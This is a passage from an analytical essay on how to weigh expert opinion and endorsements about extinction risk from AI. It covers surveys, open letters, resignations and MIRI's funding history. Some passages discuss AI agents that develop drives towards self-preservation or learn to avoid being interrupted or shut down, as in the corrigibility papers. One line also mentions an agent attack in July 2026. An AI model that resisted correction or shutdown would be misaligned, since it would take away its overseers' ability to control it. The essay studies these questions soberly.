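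Levy objects that it takes expertise to judge whether experts are independent enough. Scientists often depend on each other for good reasons. A biologist relies on the theory of evolution without having tested it herself, and drops lines of research because others in her field have abandoned them. Outsiders can't easily tell this from herding, which is why climate contrarians can sound plausible when they accuse the scientific consensus of "groupthink". Levy thinks people can use criteria like Goldman's only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. If he is right, a reader who starts by trusting the wrong people will apply the five tests and end up trusting more of them. That is a danger in this dispute, where each side has its own favoured authorities. But some dependence is obvious to outsiders, such as when a survey's respondents all come from one invitation list.

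Credentials help less than usual here. A degree in machine learning shows that someone has mastered the methods their teachers regard as fundamental, but no institution has an established way to certify people in judging whether machine learning will end in disaster.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The comparison is informative because the non-profits had no product to sell. A similar one would be hard to set up for AI risk, because nearly everyone who knows much about the subject earns a living either by building AI or by working on its risks. Goldman is more concerned about a bias shared by a whole discipline, because outsiders have trouble seeing it and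 every extra expert they consult has it too. He suggests that a research community might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to win funding. Dietterich's argument about funding raises much the same suspicion about risk-focused groups and his own field.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of his five kinds of evidence about who is an expert. His example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can make that prediction now, but anyone there on the day will be able to check it. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something other people don't. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way. If it happened, nobody would be left to check them, and if it hadn't happened by 2050, a forecast of 20 per cent could still have been reasonable. People can check predictions about intermediate steps, such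 as how fast AI improves and how systems behave in tests. They can also look at superforecasters' records on other subjects, though success there may not carry over.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Part of the trouble is that no single subject covers the question. An estimate of extinction-level risk draws on at least four kinds of knowledge:

- how people build AI systems, including what training can and cannot control
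- the alignment literature, with its arguments about how very capable systems would behave
- forecasting, which is the skill of turning mixed evidence into probabilities that match how often things happen
- how governments, companies and the public respond to danger, since a catastrophe also requires that nobody stops it in time.

No group has all the relevant expertise. A machine learning researcher may never have studied how a regulator works, and an alignment specialist may never have trained a large model. Good forecasters often know little about either field. Historians of nuclear weapons know a lot about how institutions handle catastrophic risks, but few of them could say whether present methods will lead to superintelligence.

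Each kind of expertise helps with a different part of the risk estimate. Engineers can contribute most on whether anyone will build superintelligence, though politics matters too, because governments might prevent it. The chance of disaster if someone does build it depends more on alignment, and on whether people would notice a failure and could still correct it. It would make more sense to ask each group about the part it knows than to ask everyone for a single overall probability, as some surveys do.

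Philosophers use the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts' confident judgments about controversies outside their own fields. By this standard, almost anyone who gives a confident overall estimate of the risk from advanced AI is trespassing, whether the estimate is 0.01 per cent or 99 per cent. This is a reason for experts to be less confident, but it isn't a reason to ignore them, because somebody has to combine the evidence from different fields.

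The groups also disagree about what counts as evidence. Field quotes the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach to AI safety with a philosophical one. Engineers start from existing systems and work on problems that are already serious, or are minor but likely to grow. Philosophers think about the limit of very advanced systems and consider thought experiments that no current system could carry out. An engineer may dismiss an argument because it rests on no data, and a philosopher may dismiss the engineer's data because they come from systems too weak to be dangerous. Each could be an expert by the standards of their own field and still consider the other an amateur.

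### How the answer depends on whom one asks

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field of existential risk, asked the people due to attend for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who allowed their answers to be published gave a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent. None of them gave an answer below the median among published AI researchers, which is about 5 per cent.

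Earlier surveys of specialists gave figures both close to the summit's and well below it:

| Who answered | Year | Respondents | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People working on long-term AI risk, at several research groups | 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% |
| People working on long-term AI risk, in Rob Bensinger's survey | 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended | 30% |
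| Authors at leading AI venues | 2023 | 2,778 in the whole survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment because of AI | 5% |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

These four figures come from different questions. The summit's question didn't mention AI, and one respondent explained that most of his probability came from other effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked about the value of the future, so a world in which everyone survived but humanity lost most of its potential would have counted. Some of the spread must come from these differences in wording.

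But Bensinger's results show that a surveyor could get a much higher or lower estimate by choosing which group to ask, even with the same wording. He sent his two questions to about 117 people at organisations including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 44 replied. On the question in the table, the mean answer was 80 per cent among respondents who listed MIRI as their affiliation and about 21 per cent among those who listed OpenAI. All of these people worked on long-term AI risk professionally.

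The mix of organisations probably also helps explain why the 75 specialists in the 2020 survey were less worried than Bensinger's respondents. Of the respondents who named an employer, about 19 per cent in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, against about 2 per cent in the 2020 survey. This can't be the whole reason, since the mean in Bensinger's survey is still about 28 per cent without the MIRI staff and those who gave no affiliation. Bensinger suggested another reason, that his respondents knew he put a high probability on disaster and might have adjusted their answers towards his.

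In 2017 he had also predicted that at least 80 per cent of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a drastic loss from unsolved technical safety problems above 10 per cent. When he asked a similar question in 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58 per cent) gave an answer above 10 per cent. The sample is small, and opinions may have shifted in four years. Still, the result suggests that someone inside the field can overestimate how far his colleagues share his alarm, so claims from either side about what "most researchers" think call for some caution.

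A more basic problem with the summit's result is that people attend a meeting about existential security because they have already decided that existential risk deserves their time, so a survey of them partly measures why they came. The organisers acknowledged this when they published the figures. Other people in the field complained that the guest list favoured one circle of opinion even among those worried about existential risk, and that the reading list promoted some of the views the survey then found to be popular. An organiser accepted the first complaint as fair for an event of this kind but thought the reading list had only a small effect.

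Selection doesn't explain all of the attendees' answers, however. They leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the scenario most associated with their movement. By a wide margin, they wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. A group selected for its fear of misaligned AI would not obviously answer that way, so this finding is probably more informative than the 25 per cent figure.

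The thousands of AI authors are also a selected group, so they aren't neutral. Someone who thinks that building AI is likely to end in disaster has a strong reason to choose another career. This selection effect is probably weaker than at the summit, because most people enter machine learning without any view about extinction. The larger group's main weakness is that many members have never had a reason to study the question.

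### What AI researchers know about the arguments

Field tried to measure how much AI experts had studied the dangers of advanced AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Of those who described their work, about two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. Field found most of the safety researchers through the fellowship programme that supported his study. One year of professional experience was enough to count as an expert, which is a fairly low bar. Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from the alignment literature, and said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

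The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned. People who wanted AGI sooner were more likely to see AI as a controllable tool.

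The clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps. The 77 per cent (78 in the paper's abstract) who thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks came from across the sample. Academics and people in industry both tended to agree, though safety researchers agreed more strongly.

Far fewer knew the literature. The term Field emphasises is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16 per cent knew a little. So at least 37 per cent had heard of it, and probably more.

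An expert can know the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. And 43 per cent were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a basic notion in machine learning theory that many of them presumably use in practice. A vocabulary test roughly indicates who has read the alignment literature, but it is a poor way to tell who has thought about the problem.

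The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the alignment terms. Field infers that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. The data support only a modest version of this claim. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in that answer.

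Some of the gaps look larger. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But only about 25 people, 23 per cent of the sample, knew the concept, so the 15 per cent who agreed were about four people. The sample's ten or so safety researchers, who know these terms from their jobs and overwhelmingly rejected the statement, may account for much of the difference.

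### Does study produce concern, or concern produce study?

If people who have studied the arguments about AI danger do tend to be more worried, one explanation is that the arguments are good, so people who study them become worried. In that case, sceptics who haven't read the literature are doubting a conclusion without having seen the evidence for it, and a reader should give more weight to the specialists. The other explanation is that worried people seek out the literature, while people who find the idea silly read one article and stop. The specialists would then be more worried than everyone else even if studying the arguments didn't make anyone more worried.

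Philosophy of religion has the same problem. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, while most philosophers in other fields do not. The specialists know the arguments for God's existence far better than their colleagues do, but few atheists change their minds because of this. They suppose that believers are more likely to take up the subject, and they may well be right. If so, counting the specialists is a poor way to judge their arguments, though the arguments could still be good.

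The comparison fits AI risk imperfectly. Many philosophers of religion were religious long before they studied philosophy, so it is often clear that the belief came first. Fewer people grow up believing that AI will kill everyone, and some who now work on the problem began as doubters. Parts of the alignment literature can also be tested. If capable systems never resisted being shut down, even in experiments designed to elicit resistance, belief in instrumental convergence ought to weaken. Such tests give the field a way to correct the biases of the people who join it, though they provide much more evidence about how systems behave than about whether humanity would survive.

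Field's survey included a small experiment to test the first explanation. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, then asked for their opinions again. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different readings had similar effects. This is weak evidence against the idea that exposure to the arguments is enough to change minds, because participants spent only five minutes with an extract and only 87 of the 111 got past the reading.

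A better experiment would recruit researchers with no firm view, pay them to study both sides for some months, and record who dropped out. Without that experiment, the best guess is that both explanations are partly true. A reader can apply Goldman's test to an individual specialist by asking whether that person would have ended up unconcerned if the arguments were bad. The answer is more likely to be yes for someone who came to the subject as a sceptic, or whose estimate has gone down as well as up, than for someone who joined the field because they were already afraid. Specialists are still the best people to ask what the arguments are, even for a reader who doubts their conclusions.

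### Does closeness to the technology help?

People at the leading AI companies see new systems months before anyone else. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025, about the prospect that AI will automate AI research. The worry is that each generation of systems could then build a better one faster than the last. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The question wasn't about extinction, so this doesn't show that those 20 accept claim 3.

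Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. All the company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly at work, while academics had often given it little thought.

The participants explained the split in several ways. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen objections from a few years earlier turn out to be false. Others pointed to pressures on each side. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raised such ideas in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The strongest believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which need to impress investors and so have a reason to exaggerate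 what their systems will do.

If academics lose some standing by talking about an intelligence explosion, they will rarely talk about it, whether or not they privately take it seriously. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that the idea is wrong, just as enthusiasm inside a company whose leaders encourage the discussion is weak evidence that it is right. Participants on both sides also said that their colleagues tended to think as they did, so the 25 opinions probably amount to fewer than 25 independent ones.

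The sample is also skewed. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 10 of the 25 who accepted came through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers. They did look for people with contrary views. On the narrow question of automation, the company researchers' view has since looked more accurate, because AI has begun to speed up its own development. This small track record, of the kind Goldman recommends, is a reason to trust insiders more about what AI will soon be able to do, but a much weaker reason to trust them about whether it will be catastrophic.

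MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, describes how confidence in a technology varies with people's distance from it. Those who build the technology and produce the evidence about it have moderate doubts, because they know about the compromises and the tests that went badly. The most confident people are slightly further away. They are committed to the technology and use or manage it, but they see mainly the finished results. The people with the greatest doubts are alienated from the institutions behind it or committed to a rival technology. A graph of uncertainty against distance therefore dips in the middle, which gives the trough its name. MacKenzie uses this pattern to reject the assumption that the people nearest a technology trust it most and those who know nothing about it fear it.

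On this account, "people who work in AI" is too broad a category. Someone who trains new models, someone who builds products on top of them and an executive who sells them could differ widely in confidence, and the last two may be the least aware of what can go wrong. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. We would expect this from the trough if most of them used AI systems and did little research on them, but the survey included fewer than twenty people from industry. The pattern also doesn't always hold, because people who have spent years on a system can become attached to it and stop seeing its faults, in which case a knowledgeable outsider may be the better judge.

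AI also complicates the idea of confidence in a technology. In missile guidance, the subject of an earlier history by MacKenzie, the main question was whether the missile would hit its target, so an engineer who doubted the guidance system doubted that the weapon worked. With AI, a researcher can be very confident that the systems will become powerful and, for that reason, doubt that anyone will be able to control them. Many of the company researchers in the 2025 interviews seem to have been in this position. So when an insider expresses confidence in AI, it matters whether they mean that it will work or that it will be safe.

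## What does it show when prominent researchers endorse or join a risk-focused group?

A prominent researcher's endorsement is some evidence that worry about advanced AI should be taken seriously. How strong that evidence is depends on how many people could have given an endorsement, whether those who did decided independently, and what exactly they endorsed. Defenders of the worry often treat the question as settled when Geoffrey Hinton signs a warning about extinction, or when a Berkeley professor advises an institute that others consider eccentric.

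### One name and ten names

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of leading researchers would publicly endorse a claim about AI if it were sound, and 5 per cent would if it were baseless. Learning that a researcher picked at random endorses the claim should then multiply the odds that it is sound by the likelihood ratio, 0.20/0.05 = 4.

But people who defend a claim look for a researcher who agrees with them rather than picking one at random. In a field with 1,000 leading researchers, a sound claim would attract about 200 endorsers and a baseless one about 50. The chance that nobody endorses the baseless claim is 0.95^1000, which is effectively zero. A defender can therefore find at least one eminent supporter whether or not the claim is sound, so the news that one exists has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. The same is true of the news that one eminent researcher thinks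 the claim is nonsense.

A random sample is much more informative. If ten out of 50 randomly chosen researchers endorse the claim, the ratio is

(0.20/0.05)^10 × (0.80/0.95)^40 ≈ 1,100.

The ten endorsements alone would give a ratio of about a million, but the 40 people who declined bring it down to 1,100. A list of signatories is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many people declined. Surveys can supply that number.

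The calculation also assumes that all 50 decided independently, but an outsider would see the same ten names if they had not. Suppose they work in ten laboratories of five people each, and everyone follows the head of their laboratory. The ten endorsements then reflect the decisions of only two of the ten heads, and the ratio is 4^2 × (0.80/0.95)^8, or about 4. If instead eight of the endorsers copied the other two, while the 40 who declined decided for themselves, then only 42 people judged the claim and two accepted it. That is just under 5 per cent, about what one would expect for a baseless claim, and the evidence favours baselessness by about 60 to 1.

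### What an endorsement costs

People sometimes sign things they don't quite believe, because a colleague asked or the wording seemed harmless. Suppose 60 per cent of researchers would believe a claim if it were true and 20 per cent if it were false, so that a researcher's sincere belief is three times as likely if the claim is true. If every believer signs a letter and half of the unbelievers sign it too, 80 per cent sign if the claim is true and 60 per cent if it is false, so a signature is only about 1.3 times as likely if the claim is true. For an act that requires so much sacrifice that no unbeliever would do it, the ratio is still 3, even if only one believer in ten does it.

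A personal sacrifice can remove doubts about whether someone sincerely believes in a danger, so that their belief counts fully as evidence. But someone who gives up a fortune over a danger is no more likely to be right about it than an equally well-informed person who worries quietly.

Endorsements also differ in what they assert:

| Act | Usual cost | What the person asserts by it |
|---|---|---|
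| Signing an open letter | Very little, especially if the employer approves | The words of the letter |
| Advising a group | Some time and some reputation | The group is worth helping |
| Co-authoring a paper | Months of work | The question is worth studying and the results are correct |
| Funding a group after reviewing its work | Money and the labour of the review | The work is a good enough bet |
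| Changing one's mind in public | Admitting an earlier mistake | The new opinion |
| Resigning | A salary, and often shares | Taking part is no longer acceptable |

Somebody can advise, fund or write papers with a risk-focused group without having any view on the probability of extinction.

### What the signatories signed

In January 2015 researchers published an open letter calling for more work on making AI robust and beneficial. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed it, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, who together wrote the standard AI textbook, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. In the *February 2015 Newsletter*, MIRI's director, Muehlhauser (2015), told supporters that the letter cited several MIRI papers and that Elon Musk had given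 $10 million for the kind of research the letter called for.

The signatories accepted little beyond claim 2, that the possibility deserves serious research. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main professional society for AI, was one of them. By 2023 he was calling the warnings about extinction vague, which was consistent with his earlier position because he had never signed such a warning.

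The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* went further. Its single sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Anyone who signed this in good faith accepted claim 1, since nobody needs to mitigate an impossible danger. They also accepted claim 4, or something very near it ("a global priority" is slightly weaker than a top one), and it would be odd to do so while denying claim 2.

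Signers didn't have to accept claim 3. A person who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign because the loss would be so large. The sentence also leaves out claims 5 and 6, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it while building the technology as fast as they could.

The organisers wrote that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to show how many others took those risks seriously. A short sentence suits that purpose because it excludes few people, but for the same reason we learn less from each signature. The statement still disproves the view that no serious researcher accepts claim 4, because Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, all signed it.

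Inferring the lower claims from the higher ones is equally risky. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* records that Gary Marcus signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training very large AI systems, which is a mild form of claim 6, yet he rejects claim 3. Lists of names also need checking, even when nobody intends to mislead. The same page, a draft with a warning about possible errors, lists Dario Amodei as a signatory of the pause letter. That is probably a mistake, since Amodei has written that slowing down made little sense in 2023.

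### The July 2026 appeal

*Pacing the Frontier*, the appeal by employees of AI companies, had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July 2026. The signatories described "a real risk" that AI's capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This is close to claim 1, though a loss of control need not be permanent, and they didn't mention extinction. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the tools for a slowdown but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Other outlets missed this distinction. ABC11, for example, headlined its story *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

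The personal comments on *Pacing the Frontier* show that people with different opinions can sign the same document. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Christian Ryan of Anthropic thought a US-supported effort mattered for the liberties of the free world. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, wanted time to understand how society would change.

Most of them also risked little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the appeal, and their most senior scientists signed it, as did Meta's chief scientist. A junior employee who agreed with the boss took no risk, and some may have signed because the boss had. This problem resembles the one in the example of the ten laboratories. The list of 1,134 names also doesn't show how many of the signatories' colleagues saw the letter and declined to sign. Adding these names to those from 2023 would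 count some people twice, because at least five of the 20 signatories displayed most prominently, including Amodei and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, had signed the earlier statement.

Critics also doubt the companies' sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports. If he is right, OpenAI's corporate endorsement shows very little. The employees' signatures show somewhat more, since most of the employees who signed don't direct the lobbying.

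### Bengio changes his mind

In a 2018 book of interviews, Bengio said he was not concerned about superintelligent machines that improve themselves. He thought it was fine for some people to study the question, but considered such scenarios "not compatible with how we build AI right now". He had signed the 2015 letter, so he too supported research into a danger he didn't expect.

By spring 2023 he had signed both the call for a pause and the extinction statement. He told the Financial Times in May that disagreement among experts "means we don't know" whether AI could be dangerous, and that people who don't know must act to protect themselves. He had moved from a mild version of claim 2 to claim 4 and part of claim 6. His argument was for caution under uncertainty, and it would apply even for someone who thought the danger was quite low.

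A public change of mind is better evidence than most signatures. Bengio didn't enter AI because he feared it, so the selection effect that makes safety specialists hard to interpret doesn't apply to him. He also had to abandon a published opinion. His 2018 objection was based on the methods of the time, so he plausibly changed his mind because the methods improved. That would be a good reason to drop the objection, though more capable machines aren't necessarily uncontrollable.

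Some researchers in any large field will change their minds, and journalists are more likely to write about one who becomes frightened than one who calms down. A fairer test is to count the views of everyone in a group chosen for some other reason. The three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award are such a group, since the committee picked them for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn of extinction. Yann LeCun said in 2018 that the desire to take over the world is correlated with testosterone rather than intelligence, and in 2023 he wrote that the alignment problem was "ridiculously overblown".

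With the invented numbers above, two endorsements out of three would give a ratio of about 13. The real figure is surely lower. Hinton and Bengio have known each other for decades and began warning in public at about the same time, so they may have influenced each other. People also cite this trio partly because two of the three gave endorsements.

### Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon gave up more by resigning from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 than he would have by signing a letter. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. He told her he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This partly answers Michael Jordan's jibe that young employees who resign in protest give up nothing, though Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

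He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners later. He didn't reveal any hidden misconduct, although the headline calls him a whistleblower.

Coxon mainly offered testimony about other people. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone before the decade is out. Marcus accepted that Coxon was in a position to know what they believe, but working alongside them did not let him observe whether they are right. As evidence about the danger itself, one resignation among thousands of employees is like one endorsement among 1,000 researchers, because somebody was likely to resign in any case.

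Others soon supported Coxon's report about his colleagues. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings that nine people, including Coxon, made within 72 hours. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called his view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would give up all his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. But Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction.

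These people didn't each decide independently to speak, since most of them were replying to Coxon or to each other. But they may have held their beliefs before they posted. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that his job there had been to think about how to prevent such an outcome. He was probably already worried and spoke that week because of Coxon's post.

The bigger weakness is that people who agree with a viral post have more reason to reply than people who think it's silly. Later the same month, Palisade Research, a risk-focused group, released video testimonials from current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of them, DeepMind's Neel Nanda, put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Such collections make it very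 hard to maintain that the fear is only marketing, but they can't show whether one employee in three shares it or one in 30.

### MIRI, a group on the margins

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute should be a good test of whether respected supporters can move a group out of the fringe. It was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent years publicising the dangers of AI. In 2013 it took its present name and turned mainly to technical research. It has always been outside mainstream academia.

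Early on, sympathetic outsiders judged the group separately from the risks it worked on. In a blog post, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) described the risks from AI as enormous and regretted that many people laughed off the discussion, but it did not recommend giving the institute money. The following year Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters, tried to persuade GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky with an endorsement. According to notes of their conversation (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn quoted a Google developer who had told a conference that people building AI "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says".

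In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) listed a "lack of impressive endorsements" among his reasons for doubting the institute. He thought that well-argued claims with such high stakes should have attracted better endorsements. People had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views, and he suspected from their speeches that both disagreed. He guessed that they might be supporting the institute's conferences, or ambitious technology in general. Clear statements from them would have changed his mind "somewhat".

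Karnofsky's inference from missing endorsements is reasonable only if people would have felt free to endorse a sound case. Open Philanthropy, which he went on to lead, later concluded that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on AI risk because they feared being associated with MIRI.

Karnofsky also criticized the argument itself. He thought advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which ranks routes and displays them but takes no action, and he complained that the institute assumed AI would act on its own. That objection is weaker now that companies have built agents on purpose. His comparison of some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use has held up better, because the systems that arrived look little like the ones its theory addressed. He still called reducing the risk of human extinction a relatively promising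 cause.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work much more thoroughly. MIRI submitted five pieces of work it considered among its best. Four technical advisers, eight outside reviewers (seven of them computer science professors) and the funder's staff assessed them, and one staff member spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research programme. Apart from one paper, the reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The funder compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which is how AI has advanced since.

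The exception was a paper about getting a theorem-proving program to reason about its own proofs. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project right away. Both internal reviewers doubted that the work mattered much for safety, since they didn't expect future AI to reason mainly by proving theorems. The paper was good evidence that its authors were competent, but much weaker evidence that they were working on the right problem.

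MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the bad reviews were about equally likely either way and shouldn't count heavily against MIRI. But a group doing poor work could make the same defence, and it leaves MIRI without any outside evidence in its favour.

### What the money meant

Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and gave MIRI $500,000 instead, "despite our strong reservations". It wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the problem of giving machines the right values, which MIRI had discussed in depth as early as 2001. It also wanted more researchers in the field and more variety among them, and it allowed for the chance that its assessment was wrong. It chose the amount to "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". MIRI (2016) announced it as the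 largest grant in its history. Someone who knew only the amount could easily have thought that Open Philanthropy endorsed MIRI's research, which it had explicitly declined to do.

At about the same time, Stuart Russell received $5.6 million to set up an academic centre for AI safety at Berkeley, as MIRI (2016) reported in its September newsletter. The funder evidently cared about AI safety far more than it admired MIRI's approach.

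A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the change largely to one very positive review of a newer MIRI result, written by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety. Open Philanthropy had previously failed to find anyone comparable who was as enthusiastic. For the reasons already given, one enthusiast found after a long search is weak evidence, though a detailed review of a particular result is stronger evidence than a signature on a letter. Open Philanthropy concluded only that MIRI's research now had a better-supported chance of proving extremely valuable, and it remained sceptical given the balance of its advisers' opinions.

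Two of the four advisers in the 2016 review were Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic and signed the July 2026 appeal. In 2017 Amodei said he could see no reason in principle why AI couldn't destroy humanity. So at least some of the people who doubted MIRI's research took the danger seriously, and their low opinion of MIRI isn't evidence that they rejected claim 1 or claim 2.

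### What a collaborator vouches for

Russell is the most distinguished researcher associated with MIRI, which lists him as an adviser on its team page. His role shows that he thought the group worth some of his time, but not that he accepts its forecasts or admires its papers. One of the outside reviewers in 2016 made this distinction, calling MIRI's researchers smart but without "real computer science sensibilities", then praising the "terrific folks" on its steering committee. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) quotes the passage and replies to it.

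Russell's own words are a better guide to his opinions. In 2014 he wrote that the case for concern needed only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster, as CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reports. That is claim 1, which is much weaker than what MIRI believed. In a 2023 lecture he went much further, saying that if researchers pursue their present approach, "we will eventually lose control over the machines". This comes close to claim 5, although he added that a different approach could produce beneficial systems.

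Joint papers can also suggest more outside support than they show. "Corrigibility" (2015) had three authors from MIRI (Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky) and one from Oxford (Stuart Armstrong). They asked how to design an agent that would let its operators correct it or switch it off, given that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent this. They examined several proposals and found that none met all their requirements. Armstrong's Oxford affiliation is weak evidence of outside approval, because he worked at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, another risk-focused group, and MIRI lists him as a research associate.

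"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), which Armstrong wrote with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, took the question a step further from MIRI. They considered an agent that learns from rewards while a human sometimes interrupts it. If interruptions reduce its rewards, the agent may learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one standard learning method, Q-learning, already avoids this problem under certain conditions, and that another method can avoid it with a small change.

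Orseau, a researcher at a leading AI company, had now spent months on a question that MIRI had helped to raise, and had stated it in terms that any machine learning specialist could check. This is real support for claim 2, but not for MIRI's forecasts, since Orseau could have written the same paper while thinking that the chance of extinction was one in a million. Co-authors vouch for a question and for each other's competence to study it. Their views on the probability of disaster count as evidence only if they state them.

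### A closed circle?

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single self-sustaining community. Its members use the same web forums and careers advice services. They also produce forecasts, research and prize competitions that reinforce the community's existing beliefs, and they carry those beliefs into companies, universities and government. If this is right, one member's endorsement of another is less independent, and so weaker evidence, than an endorsement from outside the community.

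MIRI's history gives the objection some support. Open Philanthropy counted MIRI as part of the effective altruism community and listed its alignment with the funder's values as a point in its favour. Paul Christiano, one of the four technical advisers, had collaborated with MIRI, although Open Philanthropy chose papers partly to avoid that conflict. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million on the recommendation of the Committee for Effective Altruism Support. Funding still connects people and groups in this community. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supports the non-profit Redwood Research, which investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings.

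Yet this circle commissioned and published hostile reviews of one of its oldest members. People who praised each other automatically would not have done that. Since members sometimes withhold their approval, it has some value when they give it, though less than an outsider's.

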